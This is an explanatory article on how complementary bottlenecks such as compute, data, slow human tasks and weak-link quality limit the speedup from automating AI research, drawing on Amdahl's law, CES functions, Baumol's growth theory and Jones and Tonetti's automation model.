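# Baumol Effects and Complementary Bottlenecks in Automated AI Research

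## How AI research is produced and what makes an input a bottleneck

Automated AI research is AI research in which AI systems do work that people used to do, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running tests and interpreting results. AI companies already automate part of their research, and AI systems now write most of their code, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much faster AI would improve if AI systems did nearly all of the work. Many economists expect bottlenecks to set the pace of progress. A bottleneck is an input whose slow growth limits output however much the other inputs grow. They consider this a form of the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, in which activities with slow productivity growth absorb a rising share of spending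 and so hold back overall growth. Others reply that these limits would take effect late, or would disappear once companies reorganized research around abundant AI labour.

Much of the disagreement about automated AI research appears in estimates of how much faster progress would be if AI did nine tenths of the work. On the simplest assumptions, progress could be at most ten times faster, and would reach that limit only if AI finished its share instantly. Other assumptions give much smaller or much larger figures. The estimate depends on what the last tenth consists of and how well the other inputs can substitute for it.

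### What goes into a research project

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked AI researchers how they work and which parts of the work AI could take over. They described repeatedly forming a hypothesis, testing it in experiments and reading the results. According to a summary by Epoch AI, the research institute that published the interviews, forming hypotheses is quick and implementation takes longer, but both are crucial. The researchers thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas. A later list from Epoch AI divides the workflow of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5.

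Suppose a team wants to know whether a new way of ordering the training text makes a language model learn faster. It needs cognitive labour, the thinking work of research, which people or AI systems can supply. People choose the question, write the code and decide what a result means. AI labour does the same kinds of work through copies of a trained model, and those copies need chips to run on; the name for this computing power is inference compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore write total labour, once an AI can fully replace a human researcher, as

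L = H + A · K_inf / c

where H is human labour, K_inf is inference compute, A is the quality of the algorithms and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. Better algorithms make each copy cheaper to run, so the same chips carry more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate how many. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. Division gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate supposes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

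To test its idea, the team trains small models with and without the change, then larger ones, because some algorithms work at large scale and fail at small scale. These runs use experiment compute. The idea enters the final training run, which produces the released model and uses training compute, only if it survives these tests. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6 and 12.3 per cent at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The estimates have wide error bars, and they measure dollars, which buy less computation in research than in a final run because research chips are idle more often. Even so, companies use most of their research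 chips for work other than training their products.

Inference, experiments and training draw on the same stock of chips, so a company that runs more AI researchers leaves less compute for testing what they propose. Outsiders cannot easily see how companies divide their compute among these uses. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to inference.

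Data is used mainly in training. It includes filtered web text, expert demonstrations and, increasingly, practice environments where a model tries a task and learns from whether it succeeded. In the example, the team is rearranging data, and it may also need a reliable test set to know whether the change helped.

AI research also involves approvals and waiting. A manager decides whether an idea deserves a large run, and someone has to approve a new model for use inside the company. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring independent evaluation at this second approval. A frontier training run can take three months or more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers also work towards ambiguous goals and often wait a long time to learn whether an algorithmic change improved the model. Forethought consulted AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate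 the Pace of AI Progress?*, and the potential bottlenecks that emerged were all inputs other than thinking: compute for large experiments, the collection of real-world data, and the time that experiments need to run.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, set out in 1967 how much a program gains from extra processors when part of it must run in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) carries the reasoning over to work with AI agents, which take the place of the processors. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on work AI can speed up, and s the factor by which AI speeds it up. The project as a whole then goes faster by

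S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The denominator is the project's new duration as a fraction of the old one. It is the sum of the untouched part, 1 − f, and the shortened part, f/s. With f = 0.9 and s = 10, the denominator is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, so S is about 5.3, and the untouched part takes up more than half of the new duration. With s = 100, S is about 9.2, and the untouched part takes up more than nine tenths. As s grows without limit, f/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − f), which is 10 here.

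The quantity f is a share of time, and "nine tenths of AI research" can easily mean something else. If coding takes 30 per cent of a project and AI writes nine tenths of the code, f is at most 0.27 and the ceiling on the overall speedup is about 1.4. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives a similar example. If generating candidate designs takes a fifth of the time and AI makes that step 20 times faster, the whole process becomes 1.235 times faster, against a ceiling of 1.25. This calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of real projects.

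*The Novelty Bottleneck* cautions that real workflows are not serial, since a team can write the next experiment while the last one runs. It also cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply to Amdahl that people with more processors tend to take on more work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. A laboratory with plentiful AI labour might likewise run many more routine studies without finishing any single hard one much earlier.

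### How well one input replaces another

Amdahl's law leaves no room for doing a project differently. A laboratory short of experiment compute might use extra thinking to design better experiments and so need fewer of them. Economists describe how far such replacement can go with a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. The usual choice in this debate is the CES function, whose initials stand for constant elasticity of substitution:

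Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is cognitive labour, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The substitution parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per worker by σ per cent.

If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can raise output without limit on a fixed stock of chips. If σ equals 1, ρ equals 0 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^α · L^(1−α). Extra labour then always raises output, but by less with each addition. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements, so a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on output.

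The ceiling follows directly from the formula. Set today's K and L both to 1, so that today's Y is also 1, and let L grow while K stays fixed. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and only the compute term remains:

ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4 (σ of about 0.7), the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) rounds this to 6 and treats it as a maximum speed, meaning that with these values, no number of AI researchers, however clever, could make AI software improve more than about six times faster than today on today's chips. The table shows how the speed approaches the ceiling for several values of ρ, with α fixed at 0.5.

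| Cognitive labour, relative to today | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

The gains differ little across values of ρ in the table's first row, but widely in the last. A laboratory that had multiplied its research labour by ten would have trouble telling ρ = −0.2 from ρ = 0, since the gains are 2.8 and 3.2. But as research labour keeps growing, the gain can't exceed 32 if ρ = −0.2, while it has no ceiling if ρ = 0.

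The weight on compute, α, also matters, although Forethought treats it as the less important parameter. With ρ still at −0.4, the ceiling is about 20 if α is 0.3 and about 2.8 if α is two thirds. Spending is a rough guide to α. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company minimizes its costs, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 per cent. At today's mix of inputs, that percentage is α for compute. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If the rest were all spent on research compute, α would be nearer two thirds than one half, but some of it goes to other things, so the estimate is only suggestive.

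Amdahl's law turns out to be a CES function with ρ = −1, in which the things that combine are the speeds of tasks instead of quantities of compute and labour. Give the accelerated tasks speed s and weight f, and the others speed 1 and weight 1 − f:

S = [f·s^(−1) + (1 − f)·1^(−1)]^(−1)

This is the earlier formula in different notation. Its ceiling, (1 − f)^(−1), is α^(1/ρ) with α replaced by the slow tasks' weight. Here ρ is −1 because the times of successive tasks add up. Cunningham and colleagues find the same form for training efficiency. If training a model requires two processes whose compute use adds up, overall efficiency A satisfies 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If each process initially uses half of the compute, improving the second alone can at most double overall efficiency, even if its compute use falls to zero.

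Amdahl's version also assumes that the untouched tasks stay at their old speed, which may be too strict. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do, and lets researchers move to those tasks as AI takes over the rest. If unlimited AI labour does nine tenths of the tasks and task outputs combine with σ = 0.5, the formula caps the gain at 100-fold, compared with tenfold under Amdahl's. All the people now work on the last tenth, so each remaining task gets ten times the labour, which multiplies the original tenfold gain by ten. This holds only if more people can speed up the remaining work. If that work consists of waiting for a training run to end, moving people there changes nothing and the ceiling stays at tenfold.

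### From research effort to progress

CES functions describe research effort at one moment, whereas improvements in AI software accumulate. The usual measure of the accumulated stock is algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues give an example: better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Whitfill and Wu describe how A grows with a law of motion that they adapt from growth economics:

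dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

The left side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves. F(K, L) is research effort, as given by the CES function, K is experiment compute, and θ is a scaling constant.

The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. At φ = 1, constant effort keeps A growing by the same percentage each year. Below 1, ideas get harder to find, so constant effort brings smaller and smaller percentage gains. With φ = 0.5, once A has quadrupled, the same effort yields half the former percentage growth, and a laboratory must increase its effort to maintain the same growth rate. Above 1, ideas get easier to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that the measured value is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Tadepalli and others write the same exponent as 1 − β, so a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.

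The exponent λ accounts for crowding. Researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and some steps have to wait for others, so doubling effort usually less than doubles the rate of discovery. Growth economists call this "stepping on toes". At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles the rate, while at λ = 0.5 it raises the rate by a factor of about 1.4.

Forethought treats the CES output as the pace of progress, which amounts to setting λ to 1. With λ = 0.5, a ceiling of 5.7 on research effort limits the initial pace to about 2.4. If φ is below 1, the percentage rate of progress then falls from that peak as the easier ideas run out, because effort can't rise further to compensate.

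### Full automation and an intelligence explosion

A self-sustaining acceleration is progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as people or chips. In a software intelligence explosion, better AI software alone drives the acceleration while the stock of hardware stays fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses "software" to mean everything except the chips, including the model's structure, the training method, the data, the prompts and the programs that let a model use tools.

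Authors differ on how dramatic an intelligence explosion must be. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, a mathematical limit that no physical system could reach. Chan and colleagues mean an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion, but not as the same thing. This distinction is reasonable, since growth whose rate doubled every thirty years would sustain itself without being dramatic. Tadepalli does equate the two, but he requires the acceleration to persist as A grows, which excludes temporary spurts.

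Full automation of research does not by itself imply an intelligence explosion, which requires the growth rate to keep rising afterwards. The mathematician I. J. Good conflated the two in 1965 when he wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. The law of motion shows how this claim can fail. If automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 and labour then grows in step with A, the growth rate of A varies as A^(φ+λ−1), ignoring compute limits. With φ = 0.2 and λ = 0.6, automation at first makes progress about 63 times faster, but every doubling of A then lowers the growth rate by 13 per cent. After ten doublings, progress is still about 16 times as fast as before automation. With φ = 0.5 and the same λ, the initial jump is identical, but every later doubling raises the growth rate by 7 per cent.

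The two cases differ in their returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. This ratio is 0.75 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Chan and colleagues call it r and state that, in a fully automated laboratory with no other limits, progress slows when r is below 1, holds steady at 1 and accelerates above 1. The first case also shows that a laboratory can progress very fast for a long time without an explosion.

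Even after automation, experiments need compute, models need data, and long training runs take months. If compute and labour are complements and compute stays fixed, research effort has a ceiling, so growth in AI labour cannot sustain an acceleration unless ideas get easier to find. A spurt can also end because one component cannot be improved any further. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, so AI can at most double the code's efficiency.

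In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even if the share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero. That share must shrink fast enough, and AI labour must also become cheaper to run, relative to the rising difficulty of new ideas. Automating more tasks is not enough because a fixed stock of chips is then spread over more work, leaving less for each task. Cheaper AI labour would also not be enough without further automation, since the tasks left to people would hold back progress. In any real laboratory, the explosion could last only for a time because, as Chan and colleagues point out, r must eventually fall below 1 when AI progress meets computational and physical limits.

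## The growth economists' case that slow tasks set the pace

Economists who expect slow tasks to hold back AI research are extending a theory about whole economies. In this theory, machines can take over most kinds of work while growth changes little for decades, because output depends on the work that people still do. The theory dates to 1967, when William Baumol tried to explain why schooling, city services and live music kept getting more expensive.

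### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* describes an economy with two sectors, one where output per worker grows steadily and one where it stays constant. His example of constant productivity was a half-hour horn quintet, which always takes two and a half hours of musicians' time. Workers can change jobs, so both sectors must pay the same wage, which rises with productivity in the fast sector. Productivity in the slow sector doesn't rise to offset the higher wage, so its product costs more and more.

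To see the effect on overall growth, suppose an economy has 100 workers, 50 in each sector, and each worker makes one unit a year. Productivity in the fast sector then grows about 3.5 per cent a year, doubling every 20 years, and buyers always want equal amounts of the two products.

| Year | Output per worker in the fast sector | Workers in the slow sector, out of 100 | Average yearly growth over the past 20 years |
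|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | |
| 20 | 2 | 67 | 1.4% |
| 40 | 4 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 60 | 8 | 89 | 0.5% |
| 80 | 16 | 94 | 0.3% |

Workers have to move to the slow sector to keep the two quantities equal. Labour is the only cost and everyone earns the same wage, so the slow sector's share of spending equals its share of workers, and both rise from 50 to 94 per cent. Overall growth falls towards zero, the slow sector's rate. Output of each product can never exceed 100 units, the amount the entire workforce could make in the slow sector.

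These results depend on how buyers respond when one product becomes more expensive relative to the other. If they always spent half their income on each product, the slow sector would keep half the workers and the economy would grow forever at half the fast sector's rate. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0 in the table and 1 in this alternative. For any σ below 1, the slow sector's share of spending still rises towards 100 per cent, but more gradually than in the table.

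### Automation at a steady pace

Baumol's slow sector never gets any help from machines. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones let machines take over one task after another in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, output combines many tasks with σ below 1. Machines do a share β of the tasks and people do the rest. If K machines spread evenly over the automated tasks and L workers over the others, output is

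Y = A · [β·(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)·(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where A is the general level of technology.

As in Tadepalli's model of AI research, automating one more task spreads machines over more tasks and concentrates workers on fewer. Concentrating labour has the same effect on output as multiplying the workforce by (1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ)). With σ = 0.5, that factor is 4 when machines do half the tasks and 100 when they do nine tenths.

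If companies automate a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, the effective workforce grows at the rate x/(1 − σ). With x at 1 per cent and σ at 0.5, output per person eventually grows at 2 per cent a year with no other source of progress. Growth stays constant even as the human share of tasks approaches zero. Capital's share of income also levels off. Automation raises it by giving machines more tasks, while the Baumol effect lowers it as machines become more abundant and their work gets cheaper. A long period of automation is therefore compatible with the roughly constant growth that rich countries have seen.

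Aghion and his co-authors then gave research the same structure, with some research tasks that machines do and some that only people can do. If companies automate research tasks at a constant pace, the stock of ideas eventually grows at the rate

g = (n + x/(1 − σ)) / (1 − φ)

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers and φ, as in the law of motion for algorithmic efficiency, measures how past discoveries affect new ones. With n at 1 per cent, φ at −2 and σ at 0.5, ideas grow by a third of a per cent a year without automation, and by 1 per cent a year if x is 1 per cent. Steady automation of research raises the growth rate, but doesn't make it keep rising. That would take an ever faster pace of automation, or the end of the need for people.

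Growth does explode in several versions of their model. If machines do every task in making goods, output equals A·K, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines. Output then grows in proportion to the stock of machines, and some of it can be invested in more machines. As long as A keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit, although it stays finite at every date.

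Full automation of research can have a more extreme effect, even if people still help to make goods. Capital (K) replaces researchers, so the number of new ideas each year is proportional to K·A^φ, where A is the stock of ideas. Because capital grows in step with ideas, that number is in effect proportional to A^(1+φ). If φ is above 0, meaning a given research effort yields more discoveries as knowledge accumulates, output reaches infinity in finite time.

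Partial automation can be enough for explosive growth when σ equals 1. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in ideas eventually raises capital by p per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capital eventually raises ideas by q per cent. If p times q is above 1, each round of this loop is larger than the last and growth explodes. When σ is below 1, a fixed set of essential human tasks prevents this. The three economists added that even full automation might not be enough, since physical laws may limit how much some essential tasks can improve.

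### What infinite software would be worth

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Computers invert matrices extremely fast, for example, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones also considers what would happen if the United States had infinite software today. Software makes up about 2 per cent of GDP, so the country would be about 2 per cent richer.

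The result follows from the CES ceiling, α^(1/ρ), with everything except software as the fixed input. If software's share of spending is s, α is 1 − s. Since 1/ρ equals σ/(σ − 1), infinite software multiplies output by

(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s = 0.02 and σ = 0.5, the exponent on the right is 1 and the gain is a factor of 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Infinite software therefore adds about 2 per cent to GDP, which matches its share of GDP, but this match holds only near σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive the formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and prefer σ = 0.3, at which infinite software adds less than 1 per cent to GDP. The table applies the formula to larger shares of spending.

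| Share of spending on the tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use a third of GDP as a rough stand-in for all cognitive work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation from the journal version of Jones's essay, which treats cognitive labour as half of all inputs. When AI takes over all of that labour, GDP rises by 19 per cent, which matches the table's entry for σ = 0.2.

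The formula leaves out some of the gain because it holds the rest of the economy fixed. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who do it now could take other jobs. If they moved to physical work and were as productive there as the people already doing it, labour on those tasks would double, and at σ = 0.3 output would rise by about 48 per cent instead of 19. This assumption is generous, since retraining takes time, but the comparison shows that much of the small result comes from treating displaced workers as idle. The example also excludes any effect of better software on the production of new ideas.

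According to Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) also works from cost shares but applies them to the automation of idea production, and suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even there. As the table shows, if AI became infinitely productive at the tasks that absorb half of research spending, research effort could at most double at σ = 0.5 and could rise by at most about a third at σ = 0.3. AI companies probably devote a smaller share of their research spending to researchers. If it is a third, as the estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests, research effort could rise by at most half at σ = 0.5.

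The boost to progress would also be temporary if ideas get harder to find. With φ = −2 and no crowding, permanently doubling research effort raises the stock of ideas in the long run to only 26 per cent above what it would otherwise have been.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti asked how much of past growth came from automation, and used the answer to project future growth. They have revised their paper several times in 2026. Version 0.4, dated 29 March and marked preliminary, covers the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023 and five industries over similar or shorter periods.

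In their model, people or machines can do each task, and companies choose whichever is cheaper. At the moment when a company switches a task to machines, both options cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines improve quickly and people improve slowly. Total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in capital and labour does not explain, therefore grows at the rate

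baseline + s_K · gap

where the baseline is the improvement of people plus any other general gains, s_K is capital's share of income, and the gap is how much faster machines improve than people.

Government statistics give total factor productivity growth of 1.2 per cent a year and a capital share of 35 per cent, but not the baseline or the gap. Jones and Tonetti estimate the baseline from growth in each worker's effective contribution, which is 2.3 per cent a year. Part of that growth, equal to x/(1 − σ), comes from concentrating labour on fewer tasks, as in the model of Aghion and his co-authors. With x at 1.7 per cent and σ at 0.3, this part is about 2.4 points, which leaves a baseline of at most about −0.1 per cent. The gap therefore has to account for essentially all productivity growth. Subtracting the baseline from productivity growth and dividing by the capital share gives a gap of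 at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Across the five industries, this lower limit ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

These limits depend on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that, on average, newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. They defend it with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines tend to do well at what people find hard, such as chess, and badly at what people find easy, such as walking. Tasks that people do slowly take a lot of labour, so on this view companies should automate them early. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that the assumption still needs an empirical test.

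They also needed the automation rate, x, which no agency records. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far companies had automated each one in successive decades. They call this their "heroic measurement", and their claim that machines improve at least 3 points faster than people depends heavily on it. If the true rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower limit on the gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 for private business, and below zero for software.

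The authors then ask what would have happened if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines continued to improve at the old ones. At least 87 per cent of productivity growth in private business would have disappeared. Machines would have done a fixed set of tasks very cheaply, and their share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 per cent. On this account, past growth came more from automating new tasks than from improving machines at tasks they already did.

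The headline gap was larger in earlier versions. Jones and Tonetti put it at 5 percentage points a year in their January slides, and the February abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) has "at least 5pp". The March version has at least 3 points. The data hardly changed, since setting σ to 0.5 in the March paper still gives the January figures. The gap shrank because Jones and Tonetti lowered σ to 0.3, which attributes less of workers' measured progress to automation.

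They chose 0.3 because a survey of many studies found a mean elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, while two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat such estimates as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because companies can also respond to prices by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other. They also cite the fall since 2000 in the share of income that goes to computers. Other modellers assume that tasks are easier to substitute. Tadepalli notes that calibrated models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, and takes 0.61 as a baseline.

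### The simulated futures

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add an equation for how ideas accumulate, with φ = −2 and no crowding. In their model, new ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, and better machines take over more tasks. Research uses a constant share of the economy's general output, so automation spreads through goods and research together. Jones and Tonetti fit the model to the rise in the automated share of tasks from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. They assume people improve by 0.5 per cent a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

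They run the model with two rates of machine progress. In one, machine productivity keeps growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity, as it has in private business since 1950. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points across the whole economy, as it has been in the computer industry. They test each rate under three assumptions about the last tasks left to people.

| | Private-business pace | Computer-industry pace |
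|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | 2.0% at the start, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at the start, over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite by about 2060 |
| If the human share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it | Growth climbs very slowly towards 19% | Income becomes infinite by about 2060 |
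| If people always do 3 per cent of tasks | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

At the private-business pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at its old rate. The three assumptions about the last human tasks make no visible difference for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from the growth rate in that period which future was coming. At the faster pace, growth can explode even if machines never do every task, as long as the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. Tadepalli's model of AI research also allows this.

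Later figures are somewhat higher. Jones's slides from May give growth of 2.0 to 3.0 per cent over the coming decades if AI continues historical patterns. If what he calls Moore's Law applies everywhere, growth rises from 4.7 per cent to 7.3 and then 13 per cent. The blog Bayesian Investor reports that a version of the paper with σ at 0.2 was circulating by July, and dates the 13 per cent growth to 2040. A lower σ alone would slow growth, so other parts of the calibration have presumably changed too.

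*Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, reports that the delay may give humanity time to deal with inequality and the risks of AI. Jones argues, however, that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring the harms forward, since breaking one link, such as the financial system's software, can be enough to do great damage. He also does not rule out rapid change. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), an Anthropic Institute working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2026 to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

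### Does the model or the pace make growth slow?

Critics disagree with Jones and Tonetti about both the model's structure and the speed of automation. The blog Bayesian Investor mostly accepts the structure but expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. It attributes nearly all of the difference to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. It expects this around 2030 and reads Jones's slower calibration as implying the 2040s or later. After that, it expects the remaining weak links to be things like energy instead of human labour. Its evidence is the rapid rise in AI's scores on cognitive tests, which it expects to carry over to physical work. The forecast depends on that step, but cognitive tests are weak evidence about robots.

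Although its own forecast turns on timing, the blog attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to the low elasticity and not to the rate of automation. Jones and Tonetti supply a formula that can test this. In the case where the human share of tasks approaches zero without reaching it, growth explodes if the following quantity is above 1:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here 0.5 per cent is the rate at which people improve, and 3 per cent is the initial growth rate of total output. Φ measures how strongly extra ideas lead to still more ideas through automation and extra output. The table gives Φ for the automation rates in the two calibrations.

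| Share of remaining human tasks that companies automate each year | σ = 0 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

At the computer industry's pace, growth eventually explodes even if tasks cannot replace one another. At the pace of private business, whether growth explodes depends on the elasticity σ, and the preferred value of 0.3 is almost exactly at the boundary. So the assumed pace affects whether growth is slow or fast more than the elasticity does, contrary to the blog's diagnosis.

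Weak links still affect the timing. By Jones and Tonetti's rough approximation, the January calibration, with σ = 0.5 and the private-business pace, reaches infinite income only after 178 years, although its Φ is 1.4. For the computer-industry calibration, the same approximation gives 23 years, while the full simulation gives about 40. They attribute this slowness to the weak links, which machines need decades to remove.

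Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model's structure, responding to the early version in which output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040. One objection is that new ideas in the model improve machines by the same proportion at every task, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks, which would speed up automation of those tasks. But a task may remain a bottleneck because research on it has repeatedly failed, in which case more money would help less than Coey expects.

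Coey also doubts that the parameters will stay constant, since AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ. With the other private-business values unchanged, a rise in φ from −2 to −1 lifts Φ from about 0.9 to 1.4. Φ also rises if AI makes people better at the tasks they keep, which the model excludes by having either a person or a machine do each task. If people improved by 2 per cent a year instead of 0.5, Φ would be about 1.5 at the private-business pace, and growth would settle at around 2 per cent instead of 0.5 if some tasks always needed people. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, AI systems that companies could accumulate as they accumulate machines. This would ease the model's main constraint, the slow growth of human labour. He concedes that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them.

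For AI research, his most important objection is that the model has only one kind of idea and so cannot represent AI that improves AI. An AI company might automate its own research in a few years while hospitals and building sites changed slowly, but this cannot happen in the model because research uses the same output and the same automation as everything else. Slow growth in the simulated economy is therefore weak evidence about the pace of progress inside an AI company. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek have built a model with separate research sectors. Jones's argument about weak links could still apply within a laboratory, but it would need estimates of σ and x for research tasks, which we cannot get from seventy years of data on farming, retail and car manufacturing.

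The Baumol effect matters less in some other models with complementary tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, machines do new tasks well enough, and soon enough, for the economy to approach full automation. The spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect, and capital's share of income rises. Low substitutability between tasks is thus compatible with quite different futures, depending on how quickly machines become competent at the tasks people still do.

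Data on the pace of automation are old and uncertain. Jones and Tonetti's figures end in 2023 for private business and in 2017 for computers, software, cars and retail, before language models came into wide use. At σ = 0.3, Φ passes 1 once companies automate 1.75 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, slightly more than the 1.7 per cent that ChatGPT's estimates imply for the past.

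## The O-ring case that one poor step spoils a project

In growth models, weak links limit how much an economy or a laboratory can produce. One badly done step can also make a research project fail, no matter how fast the other steps went.

Ideas and chips are complements in quantity, so a laboratory with few chips gets few results, but those results are sound. If the test questions have leaked into the training data, however, even a perfectly executed training run produces a meaningless score, and so do ten more runs. The steps are then complements in quality, because good work on one step adds little unless the others are good too.

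### Multiplying qualities

The economist Michael Kremer modelled this dependence in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Suppose a product takes n steps, and let qᵢ be the quality of step i, between 0 and 1. One can read qᵢ as the chance that the step contains no fatal mistake. Leaving aside the scale of production, the expected value of the product, as a share of its value when everything goes right, is

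Y = q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

Ten steps of quality 0.95 multiply to about 0.60, while nine perfect steps and one of quality 0.5 multiply to 0.5. Average quality is 0.95 in both cases, so the damage from one bad step doesn't show up in the average. The product can never exceed the quality of the worst step.

This formula has the Cobb-Douglas form, but it has a ceiling because quality can't rise above 1. Once nine steps are perfect, only the tenth can improve. Kremer also assumed that extra people can't make up for poor work on a step.

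Improving one step raises Y in proportion to the product of the others. If the other nine steps are at 0.95, raising the tenth from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.32. If the other nine are at 0.8, the same improvement adds only 0.07. Kremer concluded that companies with skilled workers gain most from hiring more of them. For automation, the formula implies that a system that is fairly good at everything may be nearly useless on long projects. With ten steps, Y is 0.11 if every step is at 0.8, 0.35 if every step is at 0.9 and 0.90 if every step is at 0.99.

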